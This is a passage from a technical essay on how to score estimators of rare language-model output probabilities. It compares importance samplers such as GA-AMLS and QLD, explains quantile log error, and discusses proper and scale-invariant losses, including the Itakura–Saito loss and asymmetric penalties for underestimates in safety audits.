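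Within each combination, the median standard deviation of log₁₀ p̂ over the five runs was at most 0.10 for GA-AMLS and 0.04 for QLD. Repeated runs therefore typically differed by a factor of at most about 1.3 for GA-AMLS and 1.1 for QLD.

Across targets, the standard deviation of the mean log error was 0.7 to 3.1 orders of magnitude for GA-AMLS and 0.6 to 1.8 for QLD. An experimenter who saw five GA-AMLS runs on one token agree within 30% would have learned almost nothing about whether the answer was off by a factor of 2 or 1,000.

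The 24 added targets make the spread across targets look somewhat worse than it would in a random sample, because Parulekar and Liu chose them for bad results in a single run. They are also the most informative part of the study. If those results had been bad luck, the new runs would have scattered widely, but they did not.

However, both methods start from a pool of 65,536 activations, which Parulekar and Liu generated once for each model and distribution and reused across runs. An unrepresentative pool would shift the estimates from all five runs together, and that shift would count as systematic error. Generating a new pool for each run might therefore show a larger run-to-run spread.

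Checks within each run also failed to reveal the problem. GA-AMLS proposes random moves to its activations and accepts or rejects each one. The theoretically recommended acceptance rate is about 57%, and even runs that badly underestimated p were close to it. In the runs that Parulekar and Liu plotted, the sampler's score became roughly uncorrelated with its earlier values within about 9 to 13 steps, out of 900 at each stage. The sampler was apparently exploring its distribution well, but the distribution was wrong. Parulekar and Liu attribute the deepest underestimates, which are most visible on the hexadecimal inputs, to the distribution's tails. The distribution treats the coordinates of an activation as independent, so it can miss activations that are extreme in several coordinates at once.

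### Quantile log error

Yang and colleagues argue that replacing spread with the relative mean squared error, the average of (r − 1)² over repeated runs, still gives a poor score for importance samplers.

Their first objection is that relative mean squared error barely penalizes underestimates. Since estimates can't be negative, the squared relative error of an underestimate is at most 1, while that of an estimate of 10p is 81 and that of 100p is 9,801. At p = 10⁻¹⁰, naive sampling with 128 samples has a relative mean squared error of about 78 million. A program that always printed zero would score 1, an apparent 78-million-fold improvement. A similar problem appeared in their own experiments, where the estimates for one token with p near 10⁻¹⁰ were the worst in the comparison, widely scattered and mostly too low, yet showed the largest improvement in relative mean squared error over naive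 sampling.

The other objection is that the distribution of estimates can be skewed. Overestimates too rare to appear in a few hundred runs can make up most of the true relative mean squared error. The measured value is then far too low until an extreme estimate occurs and makes it jump. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with two constructed estimators, one of which usually underestimates but has a long upper tail. Its relative mean squared error is higher than the other's over a million runs but lower over about a hundred, because the smaller sample misses the tail.

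Their replacement is the score described earlier, which they call the quantile log error. For N samples per estimate,

E₀.₉₅(N; p) = the 95th percentile of |log₁₀(p̂/p)| over repeated runs.

The score includes runs that return zero and assigns them an error of +∞, so it is infinite if more than 5% of runs return zero.

Quantile log error gives sensible scores for the earlier examples. The load example scores 1.0 because every run is ten times too low. The million-point example scores 0.3, which corresponds to a factor of two. The estimator that returns zero in 99% of runs scores infinity. Computing these scores requires p, so quantile log error can expose a missed region on a test problem, where p is known, but not on a new one.

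In exchange for this stability, the score doesn't reflect how bad the worst 5% of runs are. Yang and colleagues made 500 estimates per event, so the errors in the worst 25 could be arbitrarily large without changing the result. An estimator that returned exactly p in 96% of runs and 1,000p in the other 4% would have a perfect score of zero, though its mean would be 41p. The score would also be perfect if the estimator returned zero in that 4%, and an auditor who used such a method to estimate 1,000 failure modes once each would get about 40 false zeros. Reporting the share of zero runs and the largest error alongside the quantile would reveal both problems, though 500 runs can still miss errors that occur much less often than once in 500 runs.

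### What Yang and colleagues found

The estimator they scored this way, Iterative Unalignment, makes small changes to a language model's weights until the event becomes common, then uses the altered model for importance sampling. A penalty keeps the altered model close to the original. When the penalty was too weak, the altered model concentrated on a few ways of producing the event and the estimates fell far below p, as in the load example. The method adjusts the penalty using the effective sample size, but Yang and colleagues warn that the effective sample size can stay high while the sampler misses whole groups of outputs.

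The 319 events come from two models, GPT-2 Small and the larger Gemma-2, and the randomness is in the model's output. Most events require a chosen token to appear somewhere in the next 10, 30 or 50 tokens. Others require three tokens, in a fixed order or in any order, or text that a simple classifier rates as profane.

On 60 GPT-2 events with p between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the geometric mean of the quantile log error was 1.17 with 128 samples per estimate, so for a typical event, 95% of estimates were within a factor of about 15 of p. Naive sampling with 128 samples would almost always return zero. Training used another 38,400 samples per event, 300 times as many. Errors were larger on Gemma-2.

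Yang and colleagues also compared methods by how many samples each needs to reach an error of 1. Naive sampling needs about 3/p, because that many samples reduce the chance of a zero estimate to 5%, and most nonzero estimates are then well within a factor of ten of p. The table gives some of their results for GPT-2.

| Event | p | Naive samples | Samples after training | Saving in samples | Saving in compute, with training |
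|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token within 10 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 87 million | 349 | 250,000× | 1,750× |
| One token within 50 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,103 | 84,000× | 949× |
| Three tokens in order | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 2,090× | 35× |
| Three tokens in any order | 3.72 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 196× | 11× |

The one-token rows are geometric means over ten events, and the three-token rows show the rarest event of each kind. Events that can happen in several orders were harder, which fits the argument about multiple failure regions. For common events, training also takes more compute than the method saves by using fewer samples. For three tokens in order with p = 2.6 × 10⁻³, the method needed 12 times fewer samples than naive sampling but about 59 times more compute.

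At this accuracy, the method needed fewer samples than naive sampling in 230 of the 235 one-token comparisons and 44 of the 47 profanity comparisons. For the 80 one-token cases with p between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the median reduction in compute was 5,670-fold, and the middle half of the reductions ranged from 1,560-fold to 16,100-fold.

Results for stricter accuracy targets are less direct. If the method missed a target with its 64,000 samples, Yang and colleagues resampled the stored estimates to imitate a budget of up to 256,000, then added simulated naive samples if that still wasn't enough. Resampling can't produce an output absent from the original 64,000, so it also misses any region they missed. Yang and colleagues stop their averaged plots at an error of 0.5, about a factor of three, because checking tighter targets would have taken too many naive samples.

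They also tested a method by Dorman and colleagues that explores whole outputs with a random walk. Including training, it was given 1.38 times the compute of a 128-sample estimate. It was accurate on moderately common events but never found the event when p was below about 10⁻⁵. Its quantile log error there is infinite, the same as for naive sampling with 128 samples.

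## Choosing a loss for a single estimate

When an estimator runs only once per target, we can't measure the spread of its estimates, so we must score it using one estimate p̂ and the known probability p. A loss maps this pair to a penalty that is zero when p̂ = p and positive otherwise. The usual losses give very different penalties for the same error.

### Six losses and their values

With r = p̂/p, the losses are:

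- squared error, (p̂ − p)², which equals p²(r − 1)²;
- absolute relative error, |r − 1|;
- squared relative error, (r − 1)²;
- absolute log error, |log₁₀ r|;
- squared log error, (ln r)²;
- the Itakura–Saito loss, 1/r + ln r − 1.

The language model papers differ in how they assign letters in the last formula. Wu and Hilton write p for the true probability and q for the estimate, so their version is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. Parulekar and Liu swap the two letters, but the loss is the same.

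| Loss | r = 10 | r = 100 | r = 1,000 | r = 1/10 | r = 1/100 | r = 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute relative error | 9 | 99 | 999 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| Squared relative error | 81 | 9,801 | 998,001 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| Absolute log error | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Squared log error | 5.30 | 21.2 | 47.7 | 5.30 | 21.2 | 47.7 |
| Itakura–Saito loss | 1.40 | 3.62 | 5.91 | 6.70 | 94.4 | 992 |

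Squared error has no row because it depends on p as well as r. Multiplying the squared relative error by p² gives it.

Because the two relative errors never exceed 1 for an underestimate, they are slightly smaller for an estimate that is a thousand times too low than for one that is twice too high. The log errors are the same for overestimates and underestimates by the same factor. The Itakura–Saito loss grows like ln r for large overestimates, where each further factor of ten adds about 2.3, and like 1/r for large underestimates, where each further factor of ten multiplies the loss by roughly ten.

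The differences between the losses nearly vanish for small errors. When r is close to 1, the Itakura–Saito loss is about half the squared relative error, which is itself close to the squared log error. An estimate 10% too high has an Itakura–Saito loss of 0.0044, and one 10% too low has a loss of 0.0058. For estimates that are double and half the true value, the losses are 0.19 and 0.31. The choice of loss would matter little if estimators of rare probabilities were usually right to within 20%.

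### Where the Itakura–Saito loss comes from

Itakura and Saito introduced the formula in 1968 in *Analysis synthesis telephony based on the maximum likelihood method*, a paper on speech transmission. They wanted to describe a short stretch of speech by a simple model of its power spectrum, the amount of power at each frequency.

The loss follows from a standard assumption about noise. Suppose a model predicts power x at some frequency, and the measured power y is random, with an exponential distribution whose mean is x. The probability density of y is then e^(−y/x)/x, and its negative logarithm is y/x + ln x. The best possible prediction, x = y, would make this 1 + ln y. Subtracting leaves

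y/x − ln(y/x) − 1,

which is the Itakura–Saito loss with y as the truth and x as the estimate. It measures how much less probable the data are under the model than under a perfect fit. *On Ambisonic Source Separation with Spatially Informed Non-negative Tensor Factorization* (2025) still derives a version for several microphones this way, from a ratio of two Gaussian likelihoods.

Audio engineers also like the loss because it is scale-invariant. Speech and music have far more power at some frequencies than at others, and minimizing squared error would fit the loud ones at the expense of the quiet ones, much as it fits rare targets poorly. *Online algorithms for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization with the Itakura-Saito divergence* (2011) credits the loss with capturing fine structure in the power spectrum. *Source Separation using Regularized NMF with MMSE Estimates under GMM Priors* (2013)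 describes it as a good measure of how different sounds seem to a listener. Economists use the same formula, under the name QLIKE, to score forecasts of how much an asset's price will vary.

None of this is much of a reason to use the loss on token probabilities, since we have no particular reason to expect an estimator's errors to follow an exponential distribution. Wu and Hilton's two other reasons are that the loss is a proper scoring rule, for which they cite *Models as Approximations II* (2016), and that it depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities.

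They illustrate the second reason with a true probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and an estimate of 10⁻¹⁰. The squared error is a negligible 10⁻²⁰, while the Itakura–Saito loss is, in their words, "very large". Since r = 10⁹⁰, 1/r is effectively zero and the loss is 90 × ln 10 − 1, or about 206. This is large compared with the table's values for overestimates, but an underestimate by a factor of only 213 gives about the same loss. If the true probability is instead 10⁻¹⁰ and the estimate is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the squared error is still 10⁻²⁰, but the Itakura–Saito loss rises to about 10⁹⁰. The example therefore shows sensitivity to small probabilities, but it uses an overestimate, for which the loss is much smaller than for an underestimate by the same factor.

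### What each loss rewards when p is uncertain

The other reason is properness, which concerns what an estimator should report when its information doesn't determine p. Suppose that among the tokens a method can't distinguish, half have p = 10⁻⁵ and half have p = 10⁻⁹. The method has to return the same number for all of them. Which number gives the lowest average loss?

Under squared error, the average loss for a reported estimate x is ½(x − 10⁻⁵)² + ½(x − 10⁻⁹)². This is smallest when x is the arithmetic mean, about 5 × 10⁻⁶.

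**Itakura–Saito loss.** Let m be the mean of the possible values of p. The average loss from reporting x is m/x + ln x plus terms that don't depend on x. Its derivative, −m/x² + 1/x, is zero at x = m, so the best report is again 5 × 10⁻⁶.

**Squared log error** is squared error applied to ln p, so the best ln x is the mean of the logarithms of the two possibilities. The best x is then their geometric mean, 10⁻⁷.

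**Squared relative error.** Dividing the squared error by p² gives each possibility a weight of 1/p². The best report is the weighted mean, which is the average of 1/p divided by the average of 1/p². Here that is (10⁵ + 10⁹)/(10¹⁰ + 10¹⁸), or about 1.0001 × 10⁻⁹.

A median minimizes expected absolute log error, and a median weighted by 1/p minimizes expected absolute relative error. If p is equally likely to be 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻⁵, every report from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ has the same average absolute log error, 2. For absolute relative error, the best report is 10⁻⁹, because the smaller value has 10,000 times the weight of the larger.

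The table gives the average loss for three possible reports.

| Report | Squared error | Squared relative error | Squared log error | Itakura–Saito loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 5.0 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.50 | 42.4 | 4,995 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 4.9 × 10⁻¹¹ | 4,901 | 21.2 | 49.0 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 12.5 million | 36.5 | 3.9 |

Here, a proper loss is one whose average is lowest at the mean. Squared error and the Itakura–Saito loss qualify, and the other four do not. One can check a loss by expanding it and ignoring any term that doesn't contain p̂. If p appears in the remaining terms only to the first power, their average depends on the uncertainty only through the mean of p, and the mean is the best report. The Itakura–Saito loss passes because the only remaining term that contains p is p/p̂. Squared log error fails because it contains the product ln p̂ × ln p.

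The mean is the right estimate to report if someone will multiply it by a cost or add it to other probabilities. Suppose a developer plans to run a system 100 million times, and the failure probability per run, p, is equally likely to be 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹. The expected number of failures is 500. The geometric mean would give 10, and the estimate that minimizes expected squared relative error would give 0.1.

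*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows how badly a mismatched loss can mislead. In its simulation of 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset's value, a "statistician" knows the process and forecasts the true mean each day, an "optimist" always forecasts 5, and a "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05. On absolute relative error, the pessimist averages 14,000, the statistician 258,000 and the optimist about 1.4 million. These averages are so large because the asset's value is sometimes almost zero. A constant forecast of 10⁻¹⁰ would average 1.00 and beat all three. The pessimist also wins narrowly on absolute error. The statistician comes first on only one of the four losses in the simulation, squared error.

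Gneiting calls absolute relative error "absolute percentage error", and uses "relative error" for the absolute error divided by the forecast instead of the outcome. The optimist scores best on relative error in Gneiting's sense. Gneiting also reserves "proper" for losses that score a whole probability distribution, and calls a loss "consistent" for the mean if forecasting the mean minimizes the expected loss. The language model papers use "proper" more loosely.

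### Properness does not reward unbiased estimators

Parulekar and Liu say that a proper scoring rule gives an estimator an incentive to report its "unbiased best estimate". This is a different property from being unbiased over repeated runs, so their statement does not imply that a proper loss favors estimators that are unbiased in that second sense.

Take an estimator that returns 0.1p or 1.9p with equal chance. Its mean is exactly p. Its average Itakura–Saito loss is 3.43, more than twice the 1.40 of an estimator that always returns 10p. Multiplying every estimate by some constant could reduce the loss, and the best constant depends on which loss is in use:

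| Loss | Best multiplier for this estimator |
|---|---|
| Squared relative error | 0.55 |
| Squared log error | 2.3 |
| Itakura–Saito loss | 5.3 |

With the multiplier of 5.3, the average Itakura–Saito loss falls from 3.43 to 0.83, even though the estimator is now heavily biased upward. This is consistent with properness. Someone who sees only p̂ knows that p is either 10p̂ or p̂/1.9. If both are equally likely, the mean is about 5.3p̂.

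By contrast, scaling down any noisy unbiased estimator by the right factor reduces its expected squared relative error. If the coefficient of variation is δ, the best multiplier is 1/(1 + δ²), so noisier estimators gain more from shrinking. An unbiased estimator with δ = 10, roughly the value for the previous section's example that returned 100p in 1% of runs, would minimize this error by dividing every estimate by 101.

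### Only one loss is both proper and scale-invariant

Wu and Hilton present their two reasons separately, but together they leave no other choice. Gneiting restates a theorem that Savage proved in 1971. Under mild smoothness conditions, a loss rewards the mean if and only if it is a Bregman loss, which means it has the form

φ(p) − φ(p̂) − φ′(p̂)(p − p̂)

for some convex function φ. This is the height of φ at p above the straight line that touches φ at p̂. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) still gives this as the standard characterization. Squared error comes from φ(x) = x² and the Itakura–Saito loss from φ(x) = −ln x.

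The derivative of a Bregman loss with respect to p̂ is φ″(p̂)(p̂ − p). If the loss is scale-invariant, meaning it depends only on r, multiplying both p and p̂ by c leaves it unchanged, so its derivative must be divided by c. The factor (p̂ − p) is multiplied by c, so φ″ must be divided by c². This holds for every c only if φ″(p̂) is a multiple of 1/p̂². Integrating (p̂ − p)/p̂² from p to p̂ gives the loss ln r + 1/r − 1.

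The Itakura–Saito loss is therefore the only loss with both properties, up to a constant multiple. Gneiting reports Patton's more general version of this result, which covers every Bregman loss that scales as a fixed power of c when p and p̂ are both multiplied by c.

Dividing some other proper loss by a power of p, so that rare and common targets count equally, does not get around the restriction, because the resulting loss is no longer proper. Gneiting proves that if the mean minimizes a loss in expectation, then multiplying that loss by a weight w(p) moves the minimum to a weighted mean, the average of p·w(p) divided by the average of w(p). Squared relative error is squared error with the weight w(p) = 1/p², and the two-point example shows how far this weight can move the best estimate.

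The same objection applies to the Shifted-Power Bregman losses, a family with adjustable asymmetry. Parulekar and Liu weight these losses by a power of p and argue that this creates no incentive to misestimate, because the total is still lowest when every estimate equals its true probability. Squared log error also has this property, yet they classify it as improper. When p is uncertain, the weight changes the best estimate to report, except at the setting where the weight is constant. At that setting, the family reduces to the Itakura–Saito loss, apart from a small correction for zeros.

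### Why not score against what happened?

Most of the literature on proper losses deals with cases where the true probability p is unknown. Baggio and Muzy (2026), in *Forecasting rare exceedance events*, forecast strong winds and heavy rain at weather stations, where each forecast is checked against a single outcome. They use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between p̂ and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), and the logarithmic score, which is −ln p̂ if the event happens and −ln(1 − p̂) if it doesn't.

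*Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (Buja, Stuetzle and Shen, 2005) defines a loss as proper if its expected value, when the event has probability p, is lowest at p̂ = p. Absolute error against the outcome is not proper, because its expected value is lowest at p̂ = 0 whenever p is below one half. It would therefore reward an estimate of zero for every rare event. Among powers of the absolute error, only the square is proper.

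Buja and colleagues show that smooth proper losses differ only in a weight function ω, which for a Bregman loss is the φ″ above. A small error costs about ½ω(p)(p̂ − p)² more than a perfect estimate. For an error of a given percentage, this extra cost varies with p as follows:

| Loss | Weight ω(p) | Cost of a small percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | constant | proportional to p² |
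| Logarithmic score | 1/(p(1 − p)) | roughly proportional to p |
| Itakura–Saito loss | 1/p² | the same for every p |

The logarithmic score, the default for training classifiers, would penalize underestimates less than overestimates by the same factor, and would give more weight to errors on larger probabilities. For small p, its expected excess over a perfect estimate is about p(r − 1 − ln r), which is 6.70p for a tenfold overestimate and 1.40p for a tenfold underestimate. These are the Itakura–Saito figures with the directions swapped, multiplied by p. An error at p = 10⁻⁵ would therefore count as much as 10,000 errors by the same factor at p = 10⁻⁹.

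The Itakura–Saito loss also has an outcome-based version. Its weight, 1/p², gives a penalty of 1/p̂ + ln p̂ − 1 if the event occurs and ln p̂ if it doesn't. The expected penalty is lowest at p̂ = p, but ln p̂ has no lower bound, and a smaller estimate scores better whenever the event doesn't occur. If p = 10⁻⁷, a sequence of 10,000 trials has a 99.9% chance of containing no event, in which case the smallest estimate scores best. In 2005 Buja and colleagues knew of no proposed scoring rule that was unbounded below like this. The problem disappears when a benchmark supplies an accurate reference probability to use in place of p.

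### When the choice matters

Every loss in the first table is zero for a perfect estimate and increases as r moves away from 1 in either direction. So if, on every target, one estimator errs in the same direction as another but by less, it scores lower on every loss.

Two losses can rank a pair of estimators differently only if the estimators err in opposite directions, or if one is better on some targets and worse on others. Suppose estimator A always returns a tenth of the true probability and estimator B always returns twenty times it. A has the lower squared log error, 5.3 against 9.0, and a far lower squared relative error, 0.81 against 361, but B has the lower Itakura–Saito loss, 2.0 against 6.7. Parulekar and Liu similarly found that the ranking of GA-AMLS and QLD depends on the loss.

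That reversal comes from asymmetry, though, and has little to do with properness. Properness matters when someone uses the loss to choose or adjust a method. Once the estimates are fixed, the loss can no longer affect them.

Wu and Hilton tuned their methods against the loss in two places. Their two importance samplers each have a temperature, which controls how strongly the sampler favors inputs that raise the target's logit. For each sampler, model and input distribution, they tried nine temperatures from 0.2 to 5 on 100 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, and kept the one with the lowest Itakura–Saito loss. They also adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to minimize the same loss on the benchmark targets. When they rescored everything with squared log error, they refitted the curves but kept the old temperatures. They describe the results as "qualitatively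 identical", which is reassuring about the ranking of methods, but the samplers might have scored somewhat better on log error if their temperatures had been tuned for it.

The effect is easiest to see in the best-constant baseline, which is the arithmetic mean of the reference probabilities under the Itakura–Saito loss and their geometric mean under squared log error. For targets spread evenly on a log scale from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, the arithmetic mean is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, which overestimates about three-quarters of the targets. The geometric mean is about 10⁻⁷, which overestimates half of them.

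The choice of loss doesn't always affect tuning. Parulekar and Liu chose the same main components for GA-AMLS whether they used squared error or Itakura–Saito loss on 100 fairly common tokens.

Properness alone doesn't settle the choice of loss, since squared error is proper but nearly useless across these targets. *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions* (2025) notes that when a model can't fit the data perfectly, the best model, and the best settings for a given model, may depend on which proper loss is used. Buja and colleagues likewise expect the choice of proper loss to matter most for rigid models with substantial bias, and less for flexible ones. Models that multiply an estimate by a constant or fit a three-parameter curve are very rigid.

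### The case for log error

Squared and absolute log error are improper, but there are still good reasons to report one of them, the most practical being that they are easy to interpret. An average |log₁₀ r| of 1 means that the estimates are typically off by a factor of ten. An Itakura–Saito loss of 1.40 could be a tenfold overestimate or a 3.7-fold underestimate, and an average of 1.40 over many targets could come from many different combinations of errors.

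Log error is also symmetric, penalizing tenfold underestimates and tenfold overestimates equally, which suits a comparison of methods whose eventual use is unknown. A single thousandfold underestimate adds as much Itakura–Saito loss as about 700 tenfold overestimates, but only as much squared log error as nine tenfold errors in either direction. Unlike the Itakura–Saito loss, log errors also allow the split between target and run variation described earlier.

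The objection to log error is that it is minimized by reporting the geometric mean, which understates the expected number of failures whenever p is uncertain. How much this matters depends on how uncertain p is. If the uncertainty about ln p is roughly normal with standard deviation s, the arithmetic mean is e^(s²/2) times the geometric mean. If an estimator is typically within a factor of two of the truth (s = 0.7), that ratio is about 1.3, and nearly the same estimate minimizes both losses. If it is typically within only a factor of ten (s = 2.3), the ratio is about 14.

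Anyone who tunes a method on log error can correct for this afterwards by multiplying the method's estimates by that factor, if they know the spread from targets similar to the new ones. The correction is unreliable when the spread is wide, because it then depends heavily on the few targets whose probabilities the method underestimates most.

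## Weighing underestimates against overestimates

An underestimate can hide a real failure, while an overestimate can raise a false alarm or lead to wasted effort on something harmless. Yang and colleagues give three uses for estimates of rare failures: deciding whether the remaining risk is tolerable, choosing what to fix before release, and allocating human oversight. In all three, an underestimate leads to too little protection. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that underestimates give developers "a false sense of security".

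Overestimates can also reduce safety. If a developer has time to fix only ten failure modes out of a hundred, overestimating the probabilities of some harmless ones can leave a dangerous one unfixed. This happens only if the overestimates are uneven, since making every estimate ten times too high leaves the order unchanged.

### The cost of a wrong decision

Suppose a failure would cost 10 million times as much as a safeguard that prevents it. The safeguard is then worth buying if the probability of failure, p, is above 10⁻⁷.

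Suppose a developer can buy a safeguard that prevents a loss of 10⁷ times its price, so it is worth buying when the probability p of that loss is above 10⁻⁷. If p is 10⁻⁶ and the estimate is 10⁻⁸, the developer skips the safeguard and accepts an expected loss of ten times its price, so the mistake costs nine times the price. If p is 10⁻⁸ and the estimate is 10⁻⁶, the developer buys a safeguard that saves only a tenth of its price, so the mistake costs 0.9 times the price. Both estimates are off by a factor of 100, but the underestimate costs ten times as much. An error of any size costs nothing if the estimate is on the same side of 10⁻⁷ as p, because the developer still makes the right decision.

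*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) treats this kind of decision as an investment with a known cost and an uncertain return. In the safeguard example, let t be the price of the safeguard divided by the cost of the failure. The developer buys if p̂ is above t. If t lies between p and p̂, the decision is wrong and adds |t − p| times the cost of the failure to the developer's expected cost. Otherwise the error in p̂ adds nothing.

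Ehm and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, every proper loss is a weighted sum of these costs over all thresholds t. Choosing a proper loss therefore means choosing how much weight to give each threshold.

### A loss with adjustable asymmetry

Parulekar and Liu give threshold t the weight t^(−α), where α is a number the user chooses. The loss is

∫ (t − p) t^(−α) dt, with t running from p to p̂.

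If p̂ is below p, the integrand is negative and the limits of integration are reversed, so the loss is still positive. A larger α gives more weight to low thresholds, which correspond to safeguards that cost little compared with the failure, so the loss penalizes underestimates more heavily.

This family includes two familiar losses. With α = 0, the integrand is t − p, so the loss is ½(p̂ − p)², half the squared error. With α = 2, the integrand is 1/t − p/t², so the loss is ln(p̂/p) + p/p̂ − 1, the Itakura–Saito loss.

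Substituting t = pu shows how the loss depends on rarity:

loss = p^(2−α) × ∫ (u − 1) u^(−α) du, with u running from 1 to r.

The integral depends only on r, so multiplying the loss by p^(α−2) makes it scale-invariant. For α other than 1 or 2, the scaled loss is

(r^(2−α) − 1)/(2 − α) + (r^(1−α) − 1)/(α − 1).

At α = 1.5 this simplifies to 2(√r + 1/√r − 2), which has the same value for r and 1/r. (The version that Parulekar and Liu use in their experiments also adds a small constant, ε, to keep the loss finite when the estimate is zero.)

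| α | r = 10 | r = 1/10 | r = 100 | r = 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.5 | 0.41 | 4,901 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 6.70 | 1.40 | 94.4 | 3.62 |
| 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 6.70 | 3.62 | 94.4 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 40.5 | 0.49 | 4,901 |

Replacing α with 3 − α swaps the penalties for overestimates and underestimates. Like relative error, values of α below 1.5 therefore favor methods that tend to underestimate. *Application Performance Modeling via Tensor Completion* (2022) describes the same bias in choosing models that predict program running times.

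For small errors, the loss at α = 1.5 is about half the squared log error, but it grows faster as errors get larger. A thousandfold error has 20 times the loss of a tenfold error, compared with nine times under squared log error.

### Choosing α from a cost ratio

To choose α, Parulekar and Liu ask the user how many times worse it is to underestimate by a factor m than to overestimate by the same factor. The question must specify m because the ratio of the two penalties approaches 1 as m approaches 1, whatever α is. For any α above 1.5, the ratio increases with m, so the ratio at the smallest error of interest is a minimum for all larger errors. At a fixed m, the ratio increases with α, so exactly one α gives the ratio the user wants, and bisection finds it.

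For example, penalizing a tenfold underestimate ten times as much as a tenfold overestimate requires α ≈ 2.24. This choice also fixes the ratio of penalties for every other size of error, at about 2 for twofold errors and 118 for hundredfold errors.

The result depends heavily on m. If the user wants the ratio of 10 to apply to twofold errors instead, α has to be 4, and the loss for a tenfold underestimate is then 1,750 times the loss for a tenfold overestimate. Few people who asked for a ratio of 10 would intend that, so it is worth checking the ratio at several sizes of error before choosing α.

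Parulekar and Liu also suggest settings for four uses. The last two columns below give the ratio of the penalty for an underestimate to the penalty for an overestimate by the same factor.

| Use | Suggested α | Ratio for twofold errors | Ratio for tenfold errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing methods in general | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Product safety oversight | 1.7 to 2.2 | 1.2 to 1.9 | 1.9 to 8.9 |
| Stress tests of the rarest events | 1.5 to 2.5 | 1 to 2.5 | 1 to 22 |
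| Audits of catastrophic risk | 3 to 6 | 4 to 60 | 100 to 350,000 |

For the last two uses they also suggest giving rarer targets extra weight. They describe the settings for product oversight as mildly averse to underestimates, similar to the Itakura–Saito loss. That description is fair for errors up to about tenfold, but at α = 2 the loss penalizes a hundredfold underestimate 26 times as much as a hundredfold overestimate, and for thousandfold errors the ratio is 168. Errors of that size are common among current estimators. The range for catastrophic risk is too wide to give much guidance, since its two ends differ by a factor of 3,500 in how they treat tenfold errors.

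### The ranking of GA-AMLS and QLD reverses

Parulekar and Liu scored both methods on the Wu and Hilton targets at α = 1.5 and α = 2, without extra weight for rarer targets. The table gives the average loss over the eight input distributions.

| Model | QLD, α = 1.5 | GA-AMLS, α = 1.5 | QLD, α = 2 | GA-AMLS, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 67.3 | 17.3 | 7.9 | 670 |
| 2 layers | 53.7 | 50.8 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
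| 4 layers | 47.0 | 27.6 | 857 | 4,547 |

GA-AMLS has the lower average for every model at α = 1.5, but QLD does at α = 2. Across the 24 combinations of three models and eight distributions, GA-AMLS does better in 20 at α = 1.5 and in none at α = 2.

The near tie on the 2-layer model comes from the hexadecimal inputs, where GA-AMLS scores 273 and QLD 66. Without them, the averages would be 19 for GA-AMLS and 52 for QLD.

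The reversal also appears with established losses outside the new family. For all three models, GA-AMLS does best on squared log error and QLD does best on the Itakura–Saito loss. QLD usually overestimates, which adds little loss at α = 2, while GA-AMLS estimates are more centered on the true values but include some severe underestimates.

The scores at α = 2 show that QLD's upward bias does not reliably prevent underestimates, although Parulekar and Liu call it a natural safeguard against them. On these targets p is at least 10⁻⁹ and no estimate can exceed 1, so an overestimate can score at most about 20. QLD's average score for the hexadecimal inputs on the 2-layer model is about 14,600, so it must have underestimated at least one of those targets by a factor of more than 14,000.

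### Should a loss reward a method for leaning high?

Parulekar and Liu conclude that a method that overestimates may be better for a cautious audit of catastrophic risk, while GA-AMLS may suit uses where false alarms are a major concern. This advice is reasonable for someone who must choose one of the two methods and act on its raw estimates, without known probabilities to correct them.

When an asymmetric loss is used to judge methods, though, it rewards them for avoiding underestimates, which takes no skill. An estimator that ignores the model and returns 10⁻⁵ for every target never underestimates in this benchmark. If the targets were spread evenly on a log scale, its loss would be 3.7 at α = 2, less than half of QLD's best average in the table.

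At α = 1.5 the same constant would score about 39, so the symmetric loss penalizes this kind of caution. However, a constant of 10⁻⁷ is never off by more than a factor of 100 on these targets, so it can't score above 16.2, which is better than both methods on all three models. Neither method's raw estimates are therefore accurate enough to beat a constant under either loss. The estimates may still contain information, since very large errors on a few targets can dominate such averages.

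A loss function that penalizes underestimates more heavily can also build in the same caution twice. In the safeguard example, the low threshold of 10⁻⁷ already reflects the severity of failure, so a developer who knows p should use it without inflating it. If p is uncertain, the developer should compare its mean with the threshold, because the expected loss from each decision is linear in p.

When p is uncertain, the best report under a scaled loss depends on α and equals the mean of p^(α−1) divided by the mean of p^(α−2). If ln p is normally distributed with standard deviation s, this is the geometric mean of p times e^((2α−3)s²/2). The best report is the geometric mean at α = 1.5, as under squared log error, and the mean at α = 2. For an estimator that is typically within a factor of ten of the truth (s = 2.3), the best report at α = 3 is about 200 times the mean.

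The Itakura–Saito loss is therefore asymmetric by the right amount for these decisions. A higher setting, such as those suggested for catastrophic risk, makes sense only if a missed failure does harm that the threshold doesn't account for, or if the people using the estimates won't adjust their threshold to the stakes. Otherwise, measuring accuracy and caution separately is clearer and lets users decide how much of one to trade for the other.

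### Reporting direction alongside size

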